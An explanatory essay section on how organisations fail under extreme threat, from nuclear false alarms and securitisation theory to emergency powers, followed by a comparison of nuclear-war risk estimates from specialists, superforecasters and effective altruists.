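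Tainter also thought, in 1988, that no single nation could collapse on its own any more, because neighbours usually absorb a failing state or prop it up, and that any new collapse would therefore be global. This makes small collapses rarer but removes much of what helped earlier societies recover. Scholars in western Europe, for example, relearned a good deal of ancient science from texts kept in Constantinople and from Arabic translations. If a catastrophe spared a few large regions, they might help the others recover in the same way, and the history of Rome would be a reasonable guide. If every region failed at once, the closest precedents would be the first civilisations, which had no one to learn from and took thousands of years to appear.

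## What do political scientists say about institutions under extreme threat?

People may never need to rebuild civilisation if the armies, agencies and governments that control dangerous technology can prevent a catastrophe. Existential-risk models often treat each of these bodies as one decision-maker with a clear aim, like the planner in Jones's growth model. Political scientists and sociologists have found that large organisations rarely behave that way and can perform at their worst in a crisis.

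### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of his book, names the two features he blamed, "complexity" and "tight coupling". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee. In a tightly coupled one, each failure triggers the next before anyone can step in.

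Other researchers studied organisations with remarkably few accidents, such as the crews of aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability" theorists think a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses, including imperfect rationality. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they recommend, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and authority for the people closest to the problem.

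The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the archives of the American nuclear forces. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war.

The theories disagree most clearly about backups. If two warning sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 100 and fail independently, both will give one on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But if one faulty computer feeds both displays, both will show a false alarm once in 100 days, and officers may trust it more because it appears on two screens.

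A backup can also be dangerous. In the 1960s the United States kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and its backup together, just as they would in a Soviet attack. The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

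### The false attack of 9 November 1979

At three in the morning, a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recalling Brzezinski's account of the call. The screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

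According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. After six minutes, officers still had no satellite data confirming the launches and decided against retaliation. Brzezinski learned that the alarm was false just before he was due to call Carter.

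The false warning of an attack came from NORAD's own equipment, but sources differ on the cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists says a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a working NORAD computer. The National Security Archive says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system.

New procedures kept training tapes off the main system, but in 1980 worn-out computer chips produced more false warnings. On 6 June the computers showed almost the same attack as on 3 June. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, reports that some crews scrambled and started their engines.

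A high-reliability theorist can point out that people used the satellites as an independent check. Defense Secretary Harold Brown took a similar view. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that he told Carter to expect another false alert but thought "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

Someone who agrees with Perrow would answer that fixing the tape problem did nothing about the chips, and that officers might have been more willing to believe the warnings on their screens during a confrontation. Sagan found a precedent from the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1962. Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida because a test tape was running as a satellite came over the horizon. The armed forces had still not eliminated this kind of mistake by 1979.

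Sagan thought that organisations often learn slowly from accidents because officers have careers to protect and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking their reports. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than high-reliability theory. Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability researcher, objected that Sagan had misrepresented the research. La Porte said that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations avoid accidents, without claiming that any organisation could. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems.

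Near-misses can't settle this dispute, because in each one something went wrong and was then caught. But Sagan's work suggests that anyone estimating the risk of nuclear war has reason to study how nuclear forces operate day to day, as well as what their leaders intend. It also shows why an extra safeguard needs testing before anyone assumes it reduces risk.

### Why war planners left out fire

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a sociologist at Stanford's centre for international security, describes a different kind of failure. For decades after American bombs burned Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the officers who planned nuclear war calculated only the damage from blast. Eden draws on physicists who had concluded that a large modern warhead would often destroy a much greater area by fire than by blast.

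Eden traces the omission of fire damage to the period before the Second World War, when American air officers committed themselves to precision bombing. They wanted to destroy particular factories, so they needed engineers who could work out what explosives did to buildings. After the war, these specialists measured blast in nuclear tests and rated how well each type of target would withstand it. Few experts worked on fire, and there was no comparable system for rating its effects. Planners then said fire was too unpredictable to include, although it was unpredictable partly because they had spent so little on predicting it.

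By the early 1990s, researchers working for the government had developed a way to calculate fire damage. The military came close to using it in war plans, then dropped it.

The planners had a reasonable defence for counting only the blast. Fire depends on the weather and on what there is to burn, so an officer who must guarantee a target's destruction may not want to rely on it. But leaving out fire leads the military to ask for more warheads than it needs and to underestimate how many people would die. The omission also matters for research on nuclear winter, because the soot that would block sunlight comes from burning cities.

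Eden's history supports the critics of existential-risk research in one respect, by showing how an organisation's choice of experts can leave a huge danger out of its calculations for decades without anyone deciding to hide it. It doesn't show that the same thing happened in existential-risk research, which had no equivalent of the military's damage ratings and was open to outside critics.

### When survival becomes a security issue

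Political scientists were writing about "existential threats" before Bostrom defined existential risk. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars, developed the theory of securitisation, which explains how an issue becomes a matter of security:

1. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually the state.
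2. The audience accepts this.
3. The government can then justify measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or rule by decree.

A government can treat the same epidemic as a health problem and debate the budget for it, or declare it a threat to the nation and send in the army. Securitisation theory doesn't assume that threats declared in this way are imaginary, but Wæver warned other scholars against applying the language of security to poverty or the environment without considering how its "us-and-them" logic would change those debates.

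In a 2020 essay, the political scientist Nathan Sears compared national security, which protects states, with human security, which protects individuals, and proposed a third framework, "existential security", for the survival of the species. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call this the first explicit attempt in existential-risk studies to define security and build policy on it. Sears hoped governments would treat threats to human survival as urgently as they already treated military threats.

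In later research, Sears asked why governments so rarely do this, and put much of the blame on rivalry between great powers. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but Soviet leaders thought the plan would preserve the American monopoly until the controls were fully in force. Both governments could see that nuclear weapons endangered everyone, but still treated them mainly as a question of national advantage.

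Hobson and Corry welcome Sears's attempt but have three objections:

- **Humanity is not a single political community.** People have disagreed violently about who counts as fully human, and talk of a shared danger can hide inequality, as Schuster and Woods also argued.
- **A risk is different from a threat.** A threat is direct, like a missile in flight, whereas a risk can be a distant possibility, like someone's future ability to build a weapon. If a possibility is enough to justify emergency measures, governments may never have to end them.
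- **The idea of security comes from the state.** Someone has to decide what humanity's survival requires. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would do so and present its own interests as everyone's.

Their second objection fits some of Bostrom's work. Besides the surveillance system in his urn paper, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2002 passage in which he argued that developing certain extinction-level technologies could count as an act of aggression, which might justify other countries in intervening by force. His example was nanobots that could destroy the biosphere. Someone who believed the danger was real might well agree with him, but a government might be wrong about the danger or use it as a pretext to invade.

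Hobson and Corry offer no detailed alternative for cases where the threat is real and normal politics is too slow. Sears could reply that governments already use emergency powers to protect states, so refusing to use them to protect humanity keeps putting states ahead of humanity.

They argue that existential-risk researchers have a blind spot, treating risks as plain facts and security as an obvious good, largely because the field grew out of rationalist traditions and had little contact with sociology, social theory or critical studies of security. This explanation is plausible, but their article is a short commentary and doesn't compare researchers from different backgrounds.

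Political scientists also disagree among themselves. Neorealists, who explain international politics by the competition for power between states, have often treated security as an objective need. Cremer and Kemp note that neorealist assumptions and game theory appear frequently in techno-utopian research, and that similar ideas helped to justify nuclear secrecy and the president's sole authority to launch an attack. Existential-risk research therefore already drew on some political science, and recruiting more neorealists would not have produced Hobson and Corry's critique.

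### Emergency powers and the "stomp reflex"

Kemp calls governments' habit of grabbing power in a crisis the "stomp reflex". He used the phrase in a BBC article, which CSER announced in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021). He and Cremer define it as governments using emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide how they use it. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution. They fear that the threat of human extinction would give governments an even better excuse for such measures.

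According to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, about 70% of countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90% have had them since 2000.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that emergency powers can make a disaster worse. They cite a 2018 working paper by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who later published the research as *Emergencies*. The published study covers up to 1,511 country-years with significant natural disasters, from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what it could then do, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They compared these scores with the number of people killed, adjusting for the number affected, national income, type of government and other factors.

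The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths, but the powers granted by a declaration did. The main coefficient implies that a country with the highest score for emergency powers would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as an otherwise similar country with the lowest score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 25% more deaths to four times as many. The power to suspend rights had the strongest link with deaths.

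Cremer and Kemp misdescribe this research when they write that deaths rise with the number of provisions an executive *uses*. Bjørnskov and Voigt's published study measures the powers a constitution makes available. Its results were no different when a government declared an emergency, although they could estimate that effect only imprecisely. The study therefore doesn't show that using emergency powers increases deaths.

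Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret their main result as causal, because earthquakes and floods strike regardless of a country's constitution. They also checked that disaster-prone countries don't have more permissive constitutions. But countries choose their constitutions, and those that give their leaders sweeping powers may differ in other ways, such as how much officials care about criticism. The statistics mostly reflect differences between countries, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if one country changed its constitution. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) repeat the finding in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* and call it unexpected.

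There is better evidence that governments break the rules in an emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the law than democracies. But Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies. This weakens the case that democratic institutions would restrain the stomp reflex during a global catastrophe.

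### Do the authorities panic?

Governments often justify emergency powers as necessary to prevent mass panic. Since the 1950s, disaster sociologists have found that panic is rare and that survivors usually help one another. In a 2008 article, Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that the people in charge deserve more attention. Officials may fear that the public will panic, cause alarm through their own actions, or panic themselves.

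After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials and journalists repeated rumours of widespread murder and looting that later proved greatly exaggerated. While people were still trapped by the flood, the mayor ordered police to stop search and rescue and deal with looters instead. Kathleen Tierney and other disaster researchers argued that the false image of a city at war encouraged this kind of response.

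Cases like this show that elite panic happens but not how often, because researchers tend to study disasters where the authorities behaved badly. Officials can also fail by staying too calm, as many did in the first weeks of Covid-19. Existential-risk researchers who assess disaster response should allow for both mistakes.

Cremer and Kemp recommend more democracy, including citizens' assemblies to review proposals for reducing risk. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. But in a 2017 study, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% approved, even when the strike would kill two million Iranian civilians. This suggests that public opinion can't be relied on to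 prevent nuclear war, though an assembly that had heard from experts might judge differently.

### Political scientists in AI governance

The claim that existential-risk research lacks political science is much weaker for AI than for most other subjects. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. His research agenda that year covered how AI might affect the balance of power and what institutions could manage it. Open Philanthropy soon gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which studies AI as a national security issue.

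Cremer and Kemp rely on Dafoe, who was working in the institution they criticised. They cite him on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along a path people can hardly change, and he co-wrote two of the studies they use to argue that democracy reduces war.

Some of this work changed how people in the field reason. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe examined whether new technologies favour attackers or defenders, a long-standing question in security studies. They argued that the answer can change with how much each side invests. A tool that finds software flaws may help attackers at first, when defenders have fixed few of them, but help defenders once they can use it to find and fix nearly all of them. On this view, nobody can call an invention a black ball without knowing how much people will spend on defence.

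In 2021 the historian Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failed American plan of 1946 for lessons about controlling AI. They found that radical proposals for international control can win support even from sceptics, but that this support may not last. The early models of an AI race left out this sort of evidence.

The field's central arguments changed much less. The case for giving priority to preventing extinction still depended on the value of the future, and the case for fearing AI still depended on whether people could control a very capable system. Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Dafoe and discusses politics in *The Precipice*, but he did not derive his one-in-ten estimate for AI from a study of how governments or companies behave.

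Sagan's questions apply directly to the organisations that build and test AI systems, and preventing the construction of a misaligned superintelligence depends on those organisations. Political scientists can help to delay or prevent it, even if, as defenders can reply, they have little to say about what happens afterwards. Sagan needed decades of declassified military records to answer his questions. Researchers who want to answer them for AI companies will need the companies' internal accounts of accidents and near-misses, and the companies still have wide discretion over what outsiders see.

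## Do nuclear specialists and effective altruists estimate the risk of nuclear war differently?

Sagan and other scholars of nuclear accidents explained how a nuclear war might start, but they rarely said how likely one was. Effective altruists usually want a probability, because they compare nuclear war with pandemics and AI before deciding where to donate or work. Researchers have now collected estimates from both groups, so we can compare them.

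"The risk of nuclear war" can mean the chance that a war happens, the number of people it would kill, or the chance that humanity would never recover. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, estimates a 20–50% chance of some kind of nuclear war in the next 100 years, about a 10% chance of one that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, and an existential risk of about 0.01%. Ignoring the slight difference in dates, these estimates imply that between a fifth and a half of nuclear wars would kill over a tenth of humanity, and that about one in 1,000 of those would be an existential catastrophe.

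### The estimates side by side

Two larger studies collected estimates from nuclear specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters.

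Their forecasts have different end dates, but we can convert each into a yearly rate. If an event has the same chance *r* of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 5% chance over the 21 years to 2045 is therefore about 0.24% a year. The tournament and survey figures are medians.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
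| 80,000 Hours | A nuclear war of any size within 100 years | 20–50% | 0.22–0.69% |
| 2022 tournament | One nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | Specialists 4.5%, superforecasters 4% | 0.6%, 0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | Specialists 5%, superforecasters 1% | 0.24%, 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Specialists 8%, superforecasters 4% | 0.11%, 0.05% |
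| 80,000 Hours | The same | About 10% | 0.14% |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Specialists 0.55%, superforecasters 0.074% | 0.007%, 0.001% |
| Ord | An existential catastrophe from nuclear war within 100 years | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 80,000 Hours | The same | About 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The rows cover different events, so a difference between their figures is not necessarily a disagreement. A terrorist bomb that killed 2,000 people would count in the second row but not in those below it. The last two rows include a permanent collapse that some people survive. The yearly rates hold only if the danger stays constant, which many of the forecasters would deny.

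Even similar rows aren't fully consistent. In 2024, superforecasters gave about the same yearly rate for 10 million deaths as superforecasters in 2022 gave for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 80 times as many people. The two groups had different members and considered different periods, but the similarity is still a reason not to read much into a twofold or threefold difference between surveys.

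The tournament compares the two communities most directly, because it also included about 15 experts on existential risk in general. Their median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 7.2%, compared with 8% for the nuclear specialists. For near-extinction, it was 0.7%, compared with 0.55%. There were only 13 nuclear specialists, and some of them may have had links to effective altruism. Still, the existential-risk experts' estimates were similar to the specialists', while the superforecasters' differed from both.

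Effective altruists disagree far more with one another. In the estimates that 80,000 Hours collected, Denkenberger, the engineer who works on emergency food, puts the yearly chance of existential catastrophe at 0.3%, while Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the yearly chance of human extinction at about six in a trillion. Extinction is a narrower category than existential catastrophe, but that can hardly explain why one estimate is 500 million times the other.

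### What the specialists said in 2024

Williams and her co-authors worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which tries to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They emailed 514 specialists and asked people to suggest two colleagues who shared their views and two who didn't. To qualify, a specialist needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The most common degree was in international relations. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires.

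The specialists' median estimate of the chance of 10 million deaths by 2045 was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. The specialists differed much more among themselves, with a quarter giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 18.5% or more.

Participants with high estimates pointed to the war in Ukraine, tension over Taiwan, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms-control treaties. Those with low estimates replied that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that leaders who expect retaliation have strong reason not to use them. Some also thought that 10 million deaths would require an extensive attack on large cities, which they considered unlikely.

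Williams and colleagues asked everyone to choose between statements about deterrence, escalation, disarmament and nuclear energy, and found no significant difference between the groups. The specialists' greater worry therefore doesn't seem to come from having less faith in deterrence. Ignorance of what specialists think doesn't explain the gap either, because superforecasters predicted the specialists' median more accurately than the specialists did and still gave lower figures themselves. The groups may agree about how nuclear politics works but differ in how they turn that understanding into a probability, with superforecasters more inclined to assume that a rare event will stay rare.

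The survey also asked how particular events before 2030 would change the forecast:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to the median specialist | Effect on the chance of 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills 500 | 5% | About three times as high |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times as high |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times as high |
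| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | No change |

The last row is surprising given Sagan's work. About half of the specialists would raise their forecast after an accidental explosion, but around 15% of participants would lower it, because they thought the shock might push governments to act. Sagan's findings give some reason to doubt this, since false alarms in the American forces continued after several frightening ones. The specialists did not dismiss organisational failure, however: the median specialist thought the risk would fall by a fifth if every nuclear power reviewed its own safeguards, and by a quarter if leaders had a secure communications network.

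Very few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and the survey was only in English. The specialists therefore included few people with direct experience of Russia, China or the two Koreas, whose decisions matter in most of the scenarios. The survey had plenty of expertise on nuclear strategy but was short of expertise in area studies. Most of the specialists worked at universities and think tanks, and few worked for governments or armed forces.

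### The Carnegie workshops

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) looked at single crises instead of whole decades. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held three one-day workshops in 2024 on American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear experts, country specialists, forecasters and a few psychologists. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people, and participants estimated the chance of moving up these steps:

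1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state.

A crisis could skip steps, but if it went through all of them and each had a 10% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Someone who thought each step had a 1% chance would get one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step produces a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result.

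The actual disagreements were often larger. For one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of an attack on a US state ranged from roughly 1 in 10²¹ to roughly 1 in 10. Those who gave the lowest figures probably just meant that it wouldn't happen, but the spread was still enormous without the extremes.

Participants said in discussion that nobody could know how a crisis would escalate, but their estimates were more confident. On average, each gave a probability of 70–75% that an all-out war would come about by one particular route of the 16 in the model. They disagreed about which route was most likely, naming at least five different ones for every crisis.

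The Carnegie Endowment found no relationship between people's field of expertise and how likely they thought escalation was. But it had so few participants, and their answers varied so much, that a fivefold gap like the one in the 2024 survey would have been hard to detect. The method may also have widened the spread, because some participants struggled with conditional probabilities and their errors multiplied at each step. Yet forecasters with excellent records can disagree almost as widely on a direct question. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London within a month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

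### When do specialists forecast better than generalists?

Track records would help us decide whose estimates to trust, but nobody has one for nuclear war. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters and helped write the 2024 survey, has some evidence on related subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. One set was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and another was about which borders would change.

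The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists' warnings were also false less often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the two groups scored about the same, with 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others.

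A country that wants a bomb has to spend years on reactors, enrichment plants and tests, and specialists know which signs to look for. A nuclear war could follow from a few decisions in a week, so its outbreak seems more like a change of borders, which often comes after a war or the sudden collapse of a government. If so, specialists' knowledge of nuclear weapons may not give them much advantage in predicting whether the weapons will be used.

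Whether specialists look alarmist depends on whom we compare them with. Tetlock and colleagues report that in 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, while other educated people put it at 18%. In 2022 and 2024, specialists were also less worried than the public, but more worried than the superforecasters.

No nuclear war happened in those 25 years, so the specialists got the better score, but this is very weak evidence that their estimate was better. The chance of 25 years without one would have been 78% if the true risk had been 1% a year, and 98% if it had been 0.1%. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 1997 should have given the lower one a probability of only about 56% by 2022. The study was also small, with 11 proliferation specialists among 34 forecasters in 1997, and its scale had no option between 0 and 10%.

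Superforecasters have excellent records on questions that resolve within months, but it isn't clear how far into the future this skill extends. By 2025, researchers had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change. Accuracy on these questions wasn't clearly related to views about long-term risks, so we can't use it to judge whether 4% or 8% is the better estimate for nuclear war.

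### Why some nuclear scholars distrust the numbers

Forecasters often start with how frequently something has happened before. In the tournament, some counted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, which gives 1.3% or 2.6% a year. Others counted no catastrophes, because the bombings killed less than a tenth of humanity. By a common statistical rule, an event that hasn't happened in 77 years could still plausibly have a yearly chance of up to 3/77, or 3.9%. The historical record is therefore consistent with nearly every estimate in the table.

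Some forecasters tried to learn more from history by counting near-misses. Their estimates depend on how many there have been and how likely each was to lead to war, and nobody has measured either number. If there have been ten, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would have been 40%. With 20 near-misses it would have been 64%, and with ten at 1% each only about 10%.

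The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who leads a research programme on nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks scholars and officials have been overconfident that nuclear crises can be controlled. In a 2017 article he argued that people avoided nuclear war in some crises partly through luck rather than through control over the weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who had lost radio contact wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused. An analyst who treats the peaceful outcome as proof that deterrence worked will underestimate how easily the crisis could have led to nuclear war.

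Pelopidas also stresses that historians can see little of the evidence. Most of what they know about near-misses comes from the United States, which has released far more records than Russia or China. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have released even less. American records have gaps too. John Bordne, a former missile technician, claims that crews on Okinawa received orders to launch in October 1962 and that an officer stopped them, but other veterans dispute the story and the government has released no record of it. Surveying 110 specialists instead of ten doesn't solve this problem, because they all rely on the same incomplete history.

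James Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, wrote in a 2019 article that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. He considered the consequences highly uncertain too, and wrote that we often don't know whether a policy such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the risk. Even so, he later edited a book that compared ways of assessing the risk, including historical case studies and expert surveys.

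Williams and colleagues admit that nuclear specialists have been cautious about assigning probabilities but, like Ord, think vague words are worse. In 1961 American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success and described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. Governments also use probabilities whether or not scholars approve. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Russia withdrew the troops, so the estimate was not tested.

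Pelopidas's objection applies to the 50% estimate for Kherson as much as to any survey. The Carnegie researchers recommend that intelligence agencies give leaders the range of individual estimates as well as the consensus. For Kherson, the range would at least have shown whether all the analysts thought the odds were even, or whether some were nearly certain and others saw hardly any danger.

### Would a nuclear winter kill everyone?

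In the tournament, the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity differed by a factor of two, but their estimates of the chance that it would cause near-extinction differed by a factor of more than seven. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause, than about war.

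The main scientific dispute is between two American groups. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, who study the climate and the atmosphere, have simulated a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In their models, the world cools by about 1–2°C for three to ten years. In 2018, a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war and found cooling of no more than 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. The groups disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

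Each side has reasons to distrust the other. Robock and Toon believe that fear of nuclear winter helps prevent war, and at least one of them helped write six of the nine studies on a list that 80,000 Hours used, compiled by Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bomb, and the US departments of energy and defence paid for Reisner's study. A separate study from 2016 broadly agrees with Robock and Toon, but a Swedish group of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons funded it. 80,000 Hours guesses that the truth is somewhere between the two sides' positions.

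More recent reviews have not settled the dispute. In 2025 the US National Academies published a study of the sequence from the choice of targets to the effects on food and society, and found large gaps in the evidence. One gap is how modern cities burn, a subject Eden found American war planners had neglected for decades. An independent scientific panel appointed by the UN to study the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

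Even a severe nuclear winter might not cause extinction. In 2022, Xia, Robock, Toon and others estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people and leave roughly three billion alive. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 study, estimated a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 that the study's worst-case scenario would kill everyone. Much of the southern hemisphere would probably escape attack, and one study found that New Zealand could still grow enough food for its people.

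The nuclear specialists in the tournament were far more pessimistic than Oman. Dividing their median probability of near-extinction by their median probability that a tenth of humanity would die implies that about 7% of such catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The same calculation gives about 2% for the superforecasters. This calculation is rough, and fewer than 5,000 survivors is a slightly easier threshold to meet than none, but there is still a large gap between the specialists and Oman.

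"Nuclear specialist" is a misleading title on this question. Someone who has spent a career on deterrence or arms control knows more than most people about how a war might start, but not necessarily about soot, wheat or fishing. Climate scientists and agronomists know more about how much food there would be, and historians of famine know more about who would get it. The low estimate of extinction risk from 80,000 Hours is closer to Oman's view than the specialists' estimate is. The effective altruists are therefore the less alarmed group here, though one might expect the opposite from a movement so concerned with extinction.

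### Preventing a war or limiting one

The MacArthur Foundation, which had been the largest donor to work on nuclear risk, announced in 2020 that it would leave the field. According to 80,000 Hours, its departure reduced philanthropic spending from around $50 million a year to around $35 million. Governments spend far more, but the largest share of the American nuclear security budget goes on modernising weapons.

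Differences between forecasters can change how valuable this money looks. The 2024 survey asked what would happen if a non-profit had $500 million to promote the communications network for leaders. The median specialist thought the money would raise the network's chances from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut a 5% risk of 10 million deaths by a quarter. Multiplying these estimates suggests that the money would lower the risk by about one in 800. The superforecasters' medians give about one in 8,000. Williams and her co-authors warn against using their results to calculate cost-effectiveness, partly because wars that kill far more than 10 million people could account for most of the expected harm.

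In a 2023 report, *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, Ruhl argued that donors had concentrated on preventing the first nuclear explosion and neglected what could be done after it. "Boom" is the explosion on a timeline, and everything to its right comes later. He reasoned that if most of the expected deaths come from all-out wars, stopping a small nuclear war from growing could save a very large number of people.

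Suppose the chance of a first nuclear strike is 10%, and 30% of first strikes lead to all-out war. The chance of all-out war is then 3%. Cutting either the 10% or the 30% by a tenth lowers that chance to 2.7%, but making a first strike less likely also prevents some smaller nuclear wars. A donor who prefers to spend on preventing escalation has to believe that the risk of escalation is cheaper to reduce, perhaps because so few people have tried.

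The Carnegie workshops give this belief mixed support. The participants' estimates usually put the most useful place to reduce risk near the top of the ladder, because most routes to an all-out war pass through those steps. But when the organisers asked for practical ways to reduce risk there, the participants often had none, and most of the suggestions they did make were about preventing first use. That could mean the problem is neglected, as Ruhl believes, or that it is too hard. The Carnegie Endowment suggests putting more effort into a lower step, the nuclear alert, which is better understood because governments have put their forces on alert before.

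Many advocates of disarmament object to plans for limited nuclear war on moral grounds, and also because leaders who think they can control such a war may be more willing to start it. In the example above, if efforts to limit escalation raised the chance of a first strike from 10% to just over 11%, the added risk would cancel out their benefit. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Some measures, such as emergency food or a communications network that still works after an attack, should avoid this problem because they give leaders little reason to strike first.

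### Which outcome matters most

Effective altruists and nuclear specialists differ more clearly in how they use the estimates. 80,000 Hours estimates a one in ten chance that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity this century. It still ranks nuclear war below its highest priorities, because it thinks the existential risk is low and gives great weight to the long-term future. Ord's table puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war.

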